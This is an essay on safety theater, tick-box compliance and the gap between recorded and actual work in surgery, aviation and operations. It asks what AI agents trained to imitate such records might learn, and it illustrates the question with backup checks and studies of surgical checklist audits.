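# Safety Theater and Checklist Compliance in Human Organizations as a Precedent for AI Agents

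## Work as written, recorded and done, and agents that learn from the record

Safety theater is conduct that looks protective but does not lower the risk. It is part of a wider problem that organizational researchers study, the gap between the safety checks a firm has on record and the care its workers took. Hospitals, airlines and construction companies keep many such records, and researchers who watch the work often find that staff skipped a recorded check, did part of it, or did it without paying attention. The gap now matters for software too, because AI developers train language models to do technical work by having them imitate records of skilled operators' work.

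For example, an operator, one of the engineers who keep a company's systems running, receives a routine request to delete an old database. The operator lists what is in it, confirms that a backup exists, writes "backup verified" on the request, and deletes the database. If someone later needs the data, restoring them takes an hour if the backup is good, but the data are gone if the backup is empty or two years old.

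### Four descriptions of one job

Safety researchers separate four descriptions of a job like this. Work-as-prescribed is the job as written in procedures, rules and checklists, here a line in the company's instructions telling operators to confirm a backup before any deletion. Work-as-imagined is how people who do not do the job think it is done. The operator's manager may picture someone opening the backup and making sure that the data would restore. Work-as-disclosed is the job as those who do it describe or record it, here two words on a form. Work-as-done is what the operator actually did. The operator may have compared the backup's date and size with the live database, or may only have seen a file with roughly the right name, and the two words on the form are consistent with both.

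The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel did the most to spread the terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) also applies "imagined" to the plans workers make for their own day. Workers quickly notice when those plans fail and adjust them, but a manager who imagines other people's work from another building, at another time, gets little such correction. Petersson, Määttä and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system*, recount that the psychologist Steven Shorrock, writing with Williams, later added work-as-prescribed and work-as-disclosed. The distinction is older than the English terms, and Hollnagel traces it to the French ergonomists Ombredane and Faverge in 1955. *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia,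 likewise separates the task a firm prescribes from the task a worker carries out.

Hollnagel does not regard the gap between written procedures and actual work as a fault in itself, since conditions change and people have to adapt. What people disclose about their work ends up in files, and *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) gives several reasons why it differs from the work: the speaker may not know the work well, may struggle to convey technical detail, or may fear the consequences of being frank.

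Fear can lead people to tell a listener what the listener already believes. In *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a set of short accounts by healthcare staff in EUROCONTROL's air traffic magazine *HindSight*, the urologist Craig McIlhenny describes the safety policy for surgical lasers. A supervisor at a distant site, who does not know local practice, writes the policy when the hospital buys the laser, and nobody updates it. Where the policy is impractical, the operating team works around it. When the supervisor visits, the team says that everyone follows it to the letter. This confirms the supervisor's false picture of the work, and if an accident follows, the hospital holds the team to the obsolete policy.

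In *Mind the Gap*, Shorrock (2021) labels work that people do but do not disclose "taboo", and gives the preparation of intravenous injections as one example. According to a pharmacist's account in *HindSight*, guidelines require staff to prepare each injection immediately before giving it, but nurses on short-staffed wards may prepare doses ahead to save time. Petersson and colleagues add that what staff disclose tends to match the work more closely where they feel safe to speak. So the accuracy of a record depends partly on who will read it and what that reader can do to the writer.

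### Checks that protect nobody

The operator can fail to protect the data in several ways and still write the same words on the form. The operator may skip the check, or run the command that displays the backup's date and size without reading the result. The operator may also read the result carefully when the backup is on the same disk that the deletion is about to wipe.

Tick-box compliance means completing the record of a check without doing what the check is for. It includes both skipped and unread checks, and can happen without laziness or bad faith. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, a study based on observation and interviews, describes a clear case. Operating teams are supposed to run through a short list of safety steps together, and a nurse confirms in the electronic chart that they did. If a box is empty, the software alerts the nurse who finished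 the charting. That nurse may not have been in the room at the time, and so can complete the record but not perform the check. One nurse described having to "correct" something she was "not in a position to see". Another said that, as a result, the chart did not reflect what had happened.

Safety clutter is the procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operations safer. Safety researchers coined the term in 2018, and it describes the activity more than the person. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) ran focus groups with construction safety practitioners and visited eleven active building sites. In *Safety clutter*, they argue that clutter usually lies in how a firm carries out an activity, not in the activity itself. A hazard briefing can be useful the first time and clutter the third. The Australian Institute of Health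 and Safety reported such a case in *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), in which a supervisor watched one crew receive the same hazard information for the same task in three meetings on one day. The third meeting could be clutter even if the crew listened closely to all three.

The terms overlap somewhat, and some researchers count tick-box practices as a kind of clutter, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More attention from the operator would fix the unread backup check. It would not help with the check of a backup stored on the disk that is going to fail, which needs a different design, or with the third meeting, which the firm could cancel.

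The term "safety theater" adapts "security theater", which the security expert Bruce Schneier applies to measures that make people feel more secure without making them so. His *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) gives two examples: guards in office lobbies who check photo identification, although nobody has explained how a visitor's having it protects anyone, and the National Guard troops who carried guns without bullets at American airports in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Documents can also be for show. The intensive-care doctor Carl Horsley, also writing in *HindSight*, reports that of 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in one healthcare organization, 28% were out of date and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, including by their authors. He says that staff often write such documents to satisfy outside agencies, and that the organization may present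 them after an incident to show that it had a policy.

A check performed for an audience can still reduce risk. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that most of what organizations do to manage safety is primarily a performance. They distinguish this "safety work" from the actual prevention of injury, but allow that it may contribute to prevention. For example, a pilot who reads a checklist aloud performs for the copilot and may catch a wrong setting by doing so. Whether a check is theater therefore depends on its effect on risk, which has to be measured.

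### Vigilance as a difference between two probabilities

Attention goes on inside a person's head, where no auditor can see it. Its effect on behavior is easier to get at. A vigilant checker stops when something is wrong and carries on when nothing is, so one can define the discrimination of a check as

discrimination = P(stop | fault) − P(stop | no fault)

that is, the chance of stopping when a fault is present minus the chance of stopping when none is. Medical statisticians rate diagnostic tests by the same difference, in the form of sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect check scores 1. A check that scores zero is only display, since the decision to stop has no connection with the state of the thing checked. The measure requires no theory of what the checker experiences, and it applies equally to a nurse, a pilot or a program.

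Suppose two operators each delete forty old databases in a year. Both follow the instructions exactly: they list the contents, run the command that displays the backup's date and size, write "backup verified", and delete. All the backups happen to be sound, and neither operator halts a deletion. Their logs match line for line. But the first operator reads the date and size each time, while the second has run the command so often that they now notice the result only when the screen shows an error. To test how well each operator's check works, the company slips 100 faulty backups and 100 sound ones into their work. For comparison, it gives the same set to a nervous colleague who halts one job in four whether or not the backup is sound.

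| Operator | Stops at 100 faulty backups | Stops at 100 sound backups | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the date and size | 90 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Displays them without reading | 12 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Stops at one job in four regardless | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The nervous colleague stops more often than the second operator and looks more careful, yet the stops carry no information about the backups.

How long the first two operators look alike depends on prevalence, the share of checked cases that contain a fault. If one backup in a hundred is faulty, a run of forty deletions has about a two in three chance of including no faulty backup, and until one turns up nobody can tell the two operators apart by their logs. Over a thousand deletions, ten of them with faulty backups, the first operator would on average destroy one database beyond recovery and the second about nine, each still marked "backup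 verified" in the second operator's log.

Discrimination also depends on the type of fault. The first operator's 0.88 applies to backups that are old or too small. The same attentive reading would score zero for a backup that has a good date and size but is on the wrong disk.

### Agents and their training data

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. It writes by choosing one fragment after another. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. When the model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent can carry out the whole database request in this way. Agents already do related work. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes systems in which an alert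 about a fault prompts an agent to diagnose and repair it. Each agent is in effect a newly hired engineer on call for a single incident.

Developers often begin preparing a model for such work by training it to reproduce demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of actions and remarks. In *MiroThinker* (2025), a paper on an open-source research agent, a demonstration is a sequence of written thoughts, actions, and the resulting observations. For the database job, it would contain a thought that a backup ought to exist, a command to display it, the resulting date and size, the remark "backup verified", and the command to delete.

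Supervised fine-tuning is further training that makes the model more likely to produce the text and actions in its demonstrations. For each fragment of a demonstration, the developers take the probability p that the model gave to that fragment, based on the text before it, and compute a penalty of −log p. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty. If training raises the probability of "verified" from 0.2 to 0.8, the penalty for that word falls from about 1.61 to about 0.22. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) trained a tool-using agent this way on 30,395 demonstrations, applying the penalty only to the agent's own words and commands. The tools' outputs stayed in the text, where they could influence what the model wrote next, but the model was not trained to predict them.

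The MiroThinker team ran no tools at this stage and supplied the recorded outputs instead, so a model can practice writing "backup verified" thousands of times with no real database involved. The training aims to make the model reproduce the recorded text. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the model's responses come to match "the exact words demonstrated".

Operations work produces a lot of text that suits this purpose. Engineers write runbooks, which list the steps for assessing and fixing known incidents (D'Antonio and Xie, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*), and postmortems, which describe what failed and how somebody resolved it. Skilled people write these documents, which link a symptom to a sequence of actions and often to an outcome. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* cites evidence that connecting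 a new incident to related past ones reduces the effort of dealing with it, and that gaps in such knowledge are a leading cause of delay. An agent can also consult a runbook while it works, without being trained on it. D'Antonio and Xie, at Amazon Web Services, studied an agent that uses runbooks to guide a human operator through an incident and then suggests edits where it found gaps, so it helps write the prescribed procedures as well as follow them.

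Runbooks are work-as-prescribed, and tickets and postmortems are work-as-disclosed. Some developers have tried to get closer to work-as-done. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool to log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, saying "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reports that after a petition with more than 1,500 signatures the company let staff pause the logging for up to thirty minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Such a log would show whether an operator ran the backup command, but not whether the operator read the result, since the keystrokes would be the same either way.

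Many demonstrations include written reasoning. In *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), for instance, a passage of reasoning precedes every action. This may not fill the gap, because someone other than the person who did the work may have written the reasoning. To build training data for *OpsLLM* (2026), a model for software operations, the developers introduced faults into a test system, recorded how it behaved, and had a language model write a step-by-step explanation for each question. A second check by a language model kept only the logically consistent explanations. Checking for consistency is sensible, but an explanation can be consistent without describing how anyone found the fault.

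The expert is often itself a model. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a review of methods for training agents, finds that the dominant pattern is to have a strong teacher model act and a student model imitate the full text of what the teacher produced. *ZeroHero* (2026) collected a larger model's runs this way and kept the successful ones. Filtering for success selects only weakly for vigilance when faults are rare. For example, all eighty deletions in the two operators' logs would pass.

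If a developer collected those eighty deletions as demonstrations, each would show the same commands in the same order, followed by the same two words. Half would come from an operator whose check scores 0.88 and half from one whose check scores 0.10, but nothing in the text would distinguish them. What does a model learn from a record that does not show whether the operator was paying attention?

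## Why actual work departs from written procedures

Both operators in the backup example followed their instructions exactly, and only their attention differed. Many workers, however, skip or change steps and then sign a form implying that they did everything as written. Some are careless, but the procedure is often part of the cause, because it assumes conditions that the worker does not find on the job.

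### How the gap opens

A procedure covers the conditions its writer thought of. Hollnagel points out that anyone imagining a job also has to imagine the conditions around it, including who is on shift and which tools are available. A chip factory can hold these conditions nearly constant, at considerable cost, but most workplaces cannot. Adding detail does not solve the problem. Suchman (1983), an anthropologist who studied office work, considered making written procedures complete an endless task, because someone still has to work out what the instructions mean in each case.

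Some procedures have gaps before anyone uses them. Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015), in *Where the rubber meets the road*, used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to analyze draft guidelines for two intensive care units. The analyst breaks a guideline into functions, which are activities such as holding a meeting or briefing a ward, then asks what starts each one, what it produces, what must already be in place, what people and equipment it needs, what controls it, and what time limits apply. If a function needs something that no other function supplies, the guideline is incomplete.

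One of the guidelines, from Denmark, covered moving patients from intensive care to a medical ward. The two departments were in conflict over these transfers. Ward staff thought patients arrived too early, and intensive care staff thought the ward prepared badly for them. Clinicians from both departments took an hour and a half to map the guideline as nine functions and compare it with how they actually worked.

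| Part of the transfer | Draft guideline | What the clinicians found |
|---|---|---|
| Joint planning meeting | A doctor and a nurse from each department meet at short notice | Unrealistic: staff were hard to bring together, and other tasks had to come first |
| Date of transfer | Intensive care needs an exact date to discharge the patient | Nobody had settled who had the authority to set it |
| Briefing the ward's staff | Depends on information from the meeting | Nobody had settled how the information would reach the ward |
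| Reassuring patients and relatives | The main purpose of the guideline, but no function for it | Neither department had an activity that did this |
| A patient who gets worse on the ward | No plan | The departments needed a joint way to avoid readmission |

Four later functions depended on the meeting, so staff who could not hold it would have had to improvise most of the transfer. The other guideline, from Australia, was meant to help surgeons and intensive care staff plan around a shortage of beds, but its 22 functions did not include telling surgeons when beds were free. Clinicians in both hospitals described their own practice in discussion and nobody observed it, so the comparison could reveal only gaps that they knew about and were willing to mention.

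Workers improvise when a procedure doesn't cover the conditions they face. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes mechanics who repair aircraft between flights. They may lack the right part, be far from base, and have half an hour before the next flight. Their improvised repairs usually work. They teach one another the methods and record them in unofficial notes, and over time the methods become the normal way to do the job.

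The official paperwork does not change, because nobody who could change it has a reason to. To the mechanic, a signature means that the job got done despite the obstacles, but the supervisor takes it to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure. Each safe flight reinforces the supervisor's belief. After an accident, investigators notice the departures from procedure, and the company tells everyone to follow the rules. The mechanics stop talking about their methods for a while, but they still need them because they still lack time and parts.

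### Rule-following, judgment and the double bind

Dekker, a safety researcher, distinguishes two models of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the best thought-out and therefore safest way to do a job. People only have to recognize a situation and apply the matching rule, so an organization becomes safer by teaching and enforcing the rules. In the second, a procedure is a resource that people use alongside other knowledge. It cannot specify every circumstance to which it applies, so safety depends on people's skill at judging when and how to adapt it. The organization should therefore find out why practice differs from the procedure and train people in that judgment.

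The before-landing checklist illustrates the second model. Most of its items are mechanical, such as lowering the landing gear and setting the flaps, and engineers could have automated them. Yet when Dekker wrote, no airliner had a fully automated version, because approaches differ in timing and workload and pilots have to fit the items to each approach.

Accident statistics seem to support the first model. An aircraft manufacturer's study named pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents, and the Flight Safety Foundation lists departures from approved procedures among the leading causes of maintenance-related accidents. Dekker objects that such studies start from accidents and look backwards. If uneventful flights contain just as many departures, finding some before a crash does not explain the crash. Dekker also cites aircraft carriers, which had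 a remarkable safety record although their crews wrote down little of how they worked. Dekker accepts that standard procedures have helped make commercial aviation safe, but objects to treating obedience to them as sufficient for safety.

Workers therefore face what Dekker calls a double bind. They can fail by sticking to a rule that does not fit or by adapting it badly, and they may get the blame either way. In 1998 the pilots of a Swissair airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, smelled burning and then saw smoke. The copilot suggested descending rapidly and dumping fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain wanted to descend more slowly and work through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators later concluded that the crew could not have landed in time even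 if they had headed straight for the airport. The pilots could not have known that, or how badly the fire had damaged the aircraft, when they had to choose.

Stricter enforcement reduces needless departures from a rule, but it also makes people more likely to follow the rule when it does not fit. Suppose a crew does 1,000 jobs, and the rule fits 900 of them. The crew departs from the rule in 90 of those 900 jobs and in 60 of the 100 where it does not fit. Management then threatens to punish departures. Needless departures fall from 90 to 18, but the crew now adapts in only 30 of the 100 jobs that require it, so failures to adapt rise from 40 to 70. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, the crew tells the two kinds of job apart as well as before but demands more evidence before departing from the rule. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of failure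 does. To reduce both, the crew has to get better at recognizing when the rule does not fit, and Dekker admits that researchers knew little about how to teach this.

### How often workers depart from procedures

Recent video evidence supports Dekker's objection to accident statistics. Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026), in *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, analyzed recordings from hard-hat cameras worn by fourteen operators as they filled rail cars and trucks with chemicals. Three coders compared 1,422 steps with the written procedures and found departures in 32.9% of them. The operators did about 15% of the steps out of order and about 10% in a different way, and about 8% involved a skipped or extra step. The coders at first agreed on only three-quarters of the steps and settled the rest by discussion, so the figures are approximate.

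The operators completed every job, but they departed from the written steps an average of about twelve times in each of the 40 recorded procedures. If any of these jobs had gone wrong, an investigator comparing it with the manual would have found plenty of "violations" to blame.

Managers tend to underestimate how often workers depart from procedures. Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The realities of procedure deviance*, interviewed 26 workers who used procedures at a chemical company and 13 administrators who managed them or related work. On average, the workers estimated that they departed from procedures 30.8% of the time, while the administrators guessed 19.8%. The three administrators who relied on internal error reports, which are a poor guide to departures that cause no error, put it at 5%. Individual answers in both groups ranged from 0% to 90%. The workers were all at one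 site and the administrators at several, so the two groups were not always thinking of the same people.

Administrators and workers also gave different reasons for departing from procedures. Five administrators mentioned unintentional departures, but no workers did, and twelve workers said they departed on purpose. Seven workers and no administrators mentioned the influence of the work group. One worker described how partners learn each other's habits and settle into a shared routine. One person's workaround can become a team's normal method this way, without anyone deciding to change the procedure.

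It is less clear whether experience makes people depart from procedures more. A 2021 survey by Hendricks and Peres found that it does. In *Worker safety goes beyond human error*, Mitchell writes that workers with more years on the job reported more departures, but the quality of the procedure predicted departures better than any characteristic of the worker. Workers who found procedures useful also reported fewer incidents and near misses. *A systems model of procedures in high-risk work environments* (2024) reports, from a survey of 174 procedure users, that the effect of experience in a position depends on the quality of the procedure, and vice versa.

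Other studies do not show the same pattern. Mendoza and colleagues found only a weak correlation with length of service, which could have been due to chance because the group was so small. In *Assessing Procedure Adherence Under Training Conditions in High Risk Industrial Operations*, Neville, Quddus and colleagues (2018) filmed workers in a realistic simulator and found that the experienced ones complied more. Much of the difference came from novices needing help or struggling with a step, which the coders did not count as full compliance. When experienced workers departed from the procedure, they skipped steps or did them incorrectly.

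Familiarity with a task may matter more than years of service. Twelve of the workers Mendoza and colleagues interviewed said they departed from procedures more often on frequent tasks, because they knew the work well enough to change the method, and fourteen said they departed less on rare ones. People may also behave differently in a training simulator, where they know someone is assessing them.

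Workload can have a large effect too. In many hospitals, nurses scan barcodes on each drug and on the patient's wristband, and a computer checks both against the prescription. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) had observers accompany 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals, without telling the nurses exactly what they were recording. The nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 drug administrations. Most often they did not scan at all, but sometimes the patient had no barcode to scan. On wards with six or more patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times the odds on wards with five or fewer. That would raise a 50% workaround rate to about 85%. Nurses' experience made no significant difference.

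### When departures become dangerous

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed its seven crew members in 1986. Rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had seen gas erode these rings on earlier flights. In *System Effects*, Vaughan gives understandable reasons for their growing confidence. After a flight with damage, the next would have less or none, so they believed they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually erosion became so common that it seemed normal for the machine.

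NASA's staff came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings without having to break rules. The Retro Report documentary *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that the agency waived its requirements for the O-rings, which made it acceptable to fly with minimal erosion. Vaughan found that managers and engineers felt reassured because they had followed all the rules. Unlike aircraft mechanics, who depart from the paperwork, NASA adjusted its paperwork to match practice as people came to consider more damage safe. The formal review before each launch did not help, because the reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information. The same pattern recurred with foam that broke off and struck the shuttle, until a piece of it destroyed *Columbia* in 2003.

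Past success was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*'s last flight. If the risk of loss had been a constant 4% per flight, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96²⁴). Even with a risk of one in nine, the chance would have been about 6%.

Practical drift is the organizational researcher Scott Snook's term for the slow separation of practice from written procedure. Snook studied the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters by two American fighter jets patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, which killed all 26 people aboard the helicopters. Different units had adapted the rules to suit their own work. For example, helicopter crews inside the zone routinely stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. That did no harm on most days, when the fighters and helicopters had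 little to do with each other. Dekker, drawing on Snook, explains that people often write rules for the worst case, when one unit's actions immediately affect another's. On ordinary days such rules look excessive, so people trim them. After the shootdown, headquarters issued new rules in documents several inches thick, which did not remove the pressure to trim.

Hollnagel, by contrast, sees the gap as a source of information, because people's adjustments are usually what makes the work succeed. He recommends keeping variation within acceptable limits instead of trying to eliminate it. His view is compatible with much of what Vaughan and Snook describe. A mechanic's useful shortcut and NASA's tolerance of O-ring erosion both grew out of repeated small successes. But NASA's engineers also believed they were within acceptable limits, and they kept widening those limits after each safe return.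 Hollnagel's advice works only if an organization bases its limits on something other than its recent record of safe outcomes.

### Telling a useful adaptation from a harmful one

The outcome of a single job is weak evidence of whether a departure from procedure was safe. In *Performance Analysis Technique* (January 2026), Ashraf, Jei and colleagues instead judge departures by their effect on the purposes of the work. They filmed workers in a training simulator draining and refilling a column on an oil-separation vessel. They then linked each written step to the task it served, and each task to wider goals such as keeping the workers and equipment safe.

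In one departure, a worker closed two valves in the reverse order. This still isolated the column, so the analysts judged it acceptable and suggested that the procedure might allow either order. In another, a worker opened a vent valve quickly instead of slowly, as instructed. The worker vented the gas successfully, but the analysts judged the departure unacceptable because pressurized gas released that fast could injure someone or damage the valve. A record of completed steps would look the same whether the worker opened the valve quickly or slowly. The method requires the analyst to know what each step is for, and this demonstration covered only one task.

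Workers' explanations for departing from a procedure are useful, but they are not enough to show that the departure is safe. Ashraf and colleagues used comments from experts and workers to sort the departures in the filmed filling operations into routine habits, efficiency measures and extra safety checks. One worker had a good reason for changing the order of steps, inspecting the bottom of a rail car before loading it because dirt or water behind a broken hatch could contaminate the product. But the scheme defines an efficiency measure as one that maintains safety, and it has no category for a shortcut that someone wrongly believes to be safe.

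Another approach is to compare results over many jobs. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) described a plan to test whether errors were more common when nurses used workarounds, and the team later reported that they were. This result is evidence against the view that the workarounds were mostly harmless. A fair comparison has to match for workload, because workarounds are more common on busy wards and a heavy workload could cause errors by itself. It also has to separate types of workaround, since scanning several patients' drugs at once carries different risks from coping with a missing wristband.

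The most direct test is to plant faults, as with the backups. A hospital could run a simulation in which the drug is sometimes wrong, and count how many mistakes reach the patient with and without the scan. It could also watch whether people stop taking a shortcut when the stakes are higher. Five of the workers Mendoza and colleagues interviewed said they departed from procedures less on hazardous tasks, as one would expect if the departures came from judgment rather than habit.

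### What manuals and logs leave out

Manuals (work-as-prescribed) and logs (work-as-disclosed) show a language model little of the judgment about when a rule does not fit. Suppose an operator deletes a test database without checking for a backup, because a script can recreate the data in a minute. If the operator writes "backup verified" out of habit, the log hides the skipped check. If the operator leaves the line blank, the log shows that the check was skipped but not why, and a model that imitates it may skip the check on a database that nobody can recreate. That is one side of Dekker's double bind, and a model that learned only from the manual risks the other. It might insist on a backup of worthless data, which is harmless here, but in an emergency it could follow a rule that no longer fits.

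To learn the difference, a model would need examples of an operator following a rule in one case and setting it aside in another, with the facts that justified each choice. Such examples may be hard to find. Loginova and Keller (2026) report that even video datasets of people carrying out procedures show few mistakes and corrections, and show them inconsistently. To address this, their system, PIE-V, adds plausible human errors and corrections to clean procedures. That could help a model recognize mistakes and recover from them, but the rail car worker's decision to inspect the bottom first was not a mistake.

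## The surgical checklist: what was recorded, what was done, and what changed for patients

Surgery has the best measurements of how far recorded care differs from actual care. Thousands of hospitals adopted nearly the same short checklist within a few years. Researchers have since watched teams use it, compared what they saw with the paperwork, and counted deaths and complications before and after hospitals introduced it.

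### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery in 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) condensed them into 19 items for the operating team to confirm aloud during three pauses.

The sign-in comes before anesthesia, while the patient can still answer questions. At least a nurse and an anesthesia professional confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the operation and its site, and has consented to the operation. They check that the site is marked, that the blood-oxygen monitor works, and that the team knows about any allergies. They also consider whether the patient's airway could be difficult to manage and, if they expect heavy bleeding, whether they have the IV lines and fluids to treat it.

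Just before the first cut, everyone in the room takes part in the time-out. They introduce themselves by name and role and confirm the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the likely blood loss, and the anesthesia and nursing staff raise their own concerns. The team also checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotic within the past hour and that the right scans are on display. The time-out is the last chance to prevent an operation on the wrong part of the body, and it gives junior staff a chance to speak up.

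The sign-out comes before the patient leaves the operating room. A nurse confirms aloud which procedure the team recorded, that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete, and that any tissue sample has the right label. The team then discusses the patient's recovery. These steps should catch a sponge left inside the patient, a mislabeled sample, or a concern that would otherwise never reach the recovery staff.

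Some checklist items have a definite answer, such as whether the patient has had the antibiotic. Others work only if people talk. When the surgeon is supposed to describe the critical steps, a tick shows that someone reached that line of the form, but not that anyone learned anything.

### Records compared with observation

Hospitals often measure checklist compliance by counting completed forms, and several teams have compared these records with what happened during operations. For *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (2021), Brown, Bermingham and colleagues sent observers into operating rooms at Flinders Medical Centre in Australia. For *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (2017), Giles, Munn and colleagues did the same at eleven Australian hospitals. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Way to Verify Checklist Compliance* (2017) describes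 how Salgado and colleagues used sound recordings to audit an American hospital.

The two most recent studies used video. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 gynecological operations. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the time-out in 212 procedures on blood vessels.

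| Study | What the figures measure | Records | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Operations with the whole checklist done correctly | 100% | 3.5% |
| Salgado's audit, in Patient Safety Solutions | Reported compliance, against checklists carried out precisely | 97.6% | 73.6% |
| Giles and colleagues | Share of the checklist completed | 86% | 27% |
| Møller and colleagues | Quality of completion | 89% | 47% |
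| Rennie and colleagues | Share of time-out items completed | 95.5% | 46.8% |

The records overstated performance every time. In the interview study *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several staff members said that colleagues marked the review as complete when it was not.

The observed figures are not comparable, however, because the studies scored different things. At Flinders an operation counted only if the team did everything correctly, so even occasional lapses lower the score sharply. On a 19-item list, a team that did each item 84% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 19 right in about 3.6% of operations (0.84¹⁹). A team that did half the items every time would score 50% on Rennie's measure and zero on the Flinders one. So the 3.5% does not mean that surgeons at Flinders ignored nearly every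 safety step.

Even within one study, "compliance" can mean several things. Pickering and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, observed 294 operations at five hospitals in the United Kingdom, where the checklist was mandatory. Teams attempted the time-out in 87.4% of operations but communicated all the required information in only 141, or 48% of all operations. The whole team was present at 77.4% of the time-outs, and the observers saw active participation in 72.8%. The share of operations in which teams attempted the time-out ranged from 42% at the worst hospital to 100% at the best.

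People also tend to work more carefully when they know someone is observing them (the Hawthorne effect), so the true figures may be lower still. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) tried to limit this effect by having operating-room staff who were not involved in a procedure take notes without the team's knowledge. They collected 854 observations at ten hospitals. In 9% of them, the observer wrote that most of the team did not pay attention, and in 4% that the team was "just going through the motions".

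Observation can also miss care that took place. An anesthesiologist may ask about allergies in the waiting area and not repeat the question in the operating room, and a microphone cannot pick up a glance at a monitor. In *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018) observed 136 operations at a hospital in Graz, Austria, and found that some teams did a check without ticking the box. In other cases, someone ticked items that nobody had answered, or the person running the checklist answered their own questions.

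In one operation at Graz, someone mentioned a mismatch in the surgical site, but the team did not stop the time-out. This case bears directly on whether the check distinguishes operations with errors from those without, while most of the audit figures count only whether a team performed a step. Biffl and colleagues noted that published research did not indicate how often the checklist catches an error.

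### Which items teams skip

Teams rarely skip confirming the patient's identity. In Colorado, they confirmed the patient and the procedure in 95% to 99% of cases, but discussed expected blood loss in only 19% and the length of the operation in 16%. In the Australian hospitals that Giles and colleagues studied, observers saw teams confirm the patient in 99% of operations but check the instrument counts in 56%. Hospitals had rules about confirming identity before the WHO checklist existed, so the checklist may have added little there. The items that depend on conversation were newer to many teams, and teams complete them less often.

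Some of these omissions may be sensible. Colleagues who work together every day do not need to introduce themselves, and expected blood loss hardly matters in a routine hernia repair. Rennie and colleagues also found that more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out and less thorough when they did, which is harder to excuse. Experience may help a surgeon remember the steps of an operation, but the surgeon still needs to hear what the anesthesiologist is worried about that day.

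Teams perform the sign-out less often than any other part of the checklist. Pickering and colleagues saw it attempted in 8.8% of operations, and completion ranged from 2% to 47% in the other studies covered by the systematic review *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*. The 2% comes from *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist*, in which Vogts, Hannam and colleagues observed 100 operations at an Auckland hospital, one of the eight where Haynes's team had first tested the checklist.

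The sign-out comes at an awkward time. Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues explain in *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* that the anesthesiologist is under pressure to wake the patient and take them to recovery, while the surgeon and nurses need to prepare for the next case. The planning meeting in the Danish transfer guideline had the same timing problem.

### What happened to patients

Some outcome studies found that the checklist had large benefits, even though these audits might suggest that it achieves nothing. Haynes and colleagues collected data on 3,733 patients at eight hospitals before the hospitals introduced the checklist, and on another 3,955 patients afterwards. The hospitals were in places as different as Seattle and rural Tanzania. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from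 11.0% to 7.0%.

Antibiotics explain part of the fall in complications. A dose shortly before the first cut helps prevent wound infections, but staff often gave it on the ward, where delays were common. Three of the hospitals started giving it in the operating room instead. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics appropriately rose from 56% to 83%, and wound infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. That fall of 2.8 percentage points is large compared with the 4-point fall in complications overall, although some patients had more than one complication.

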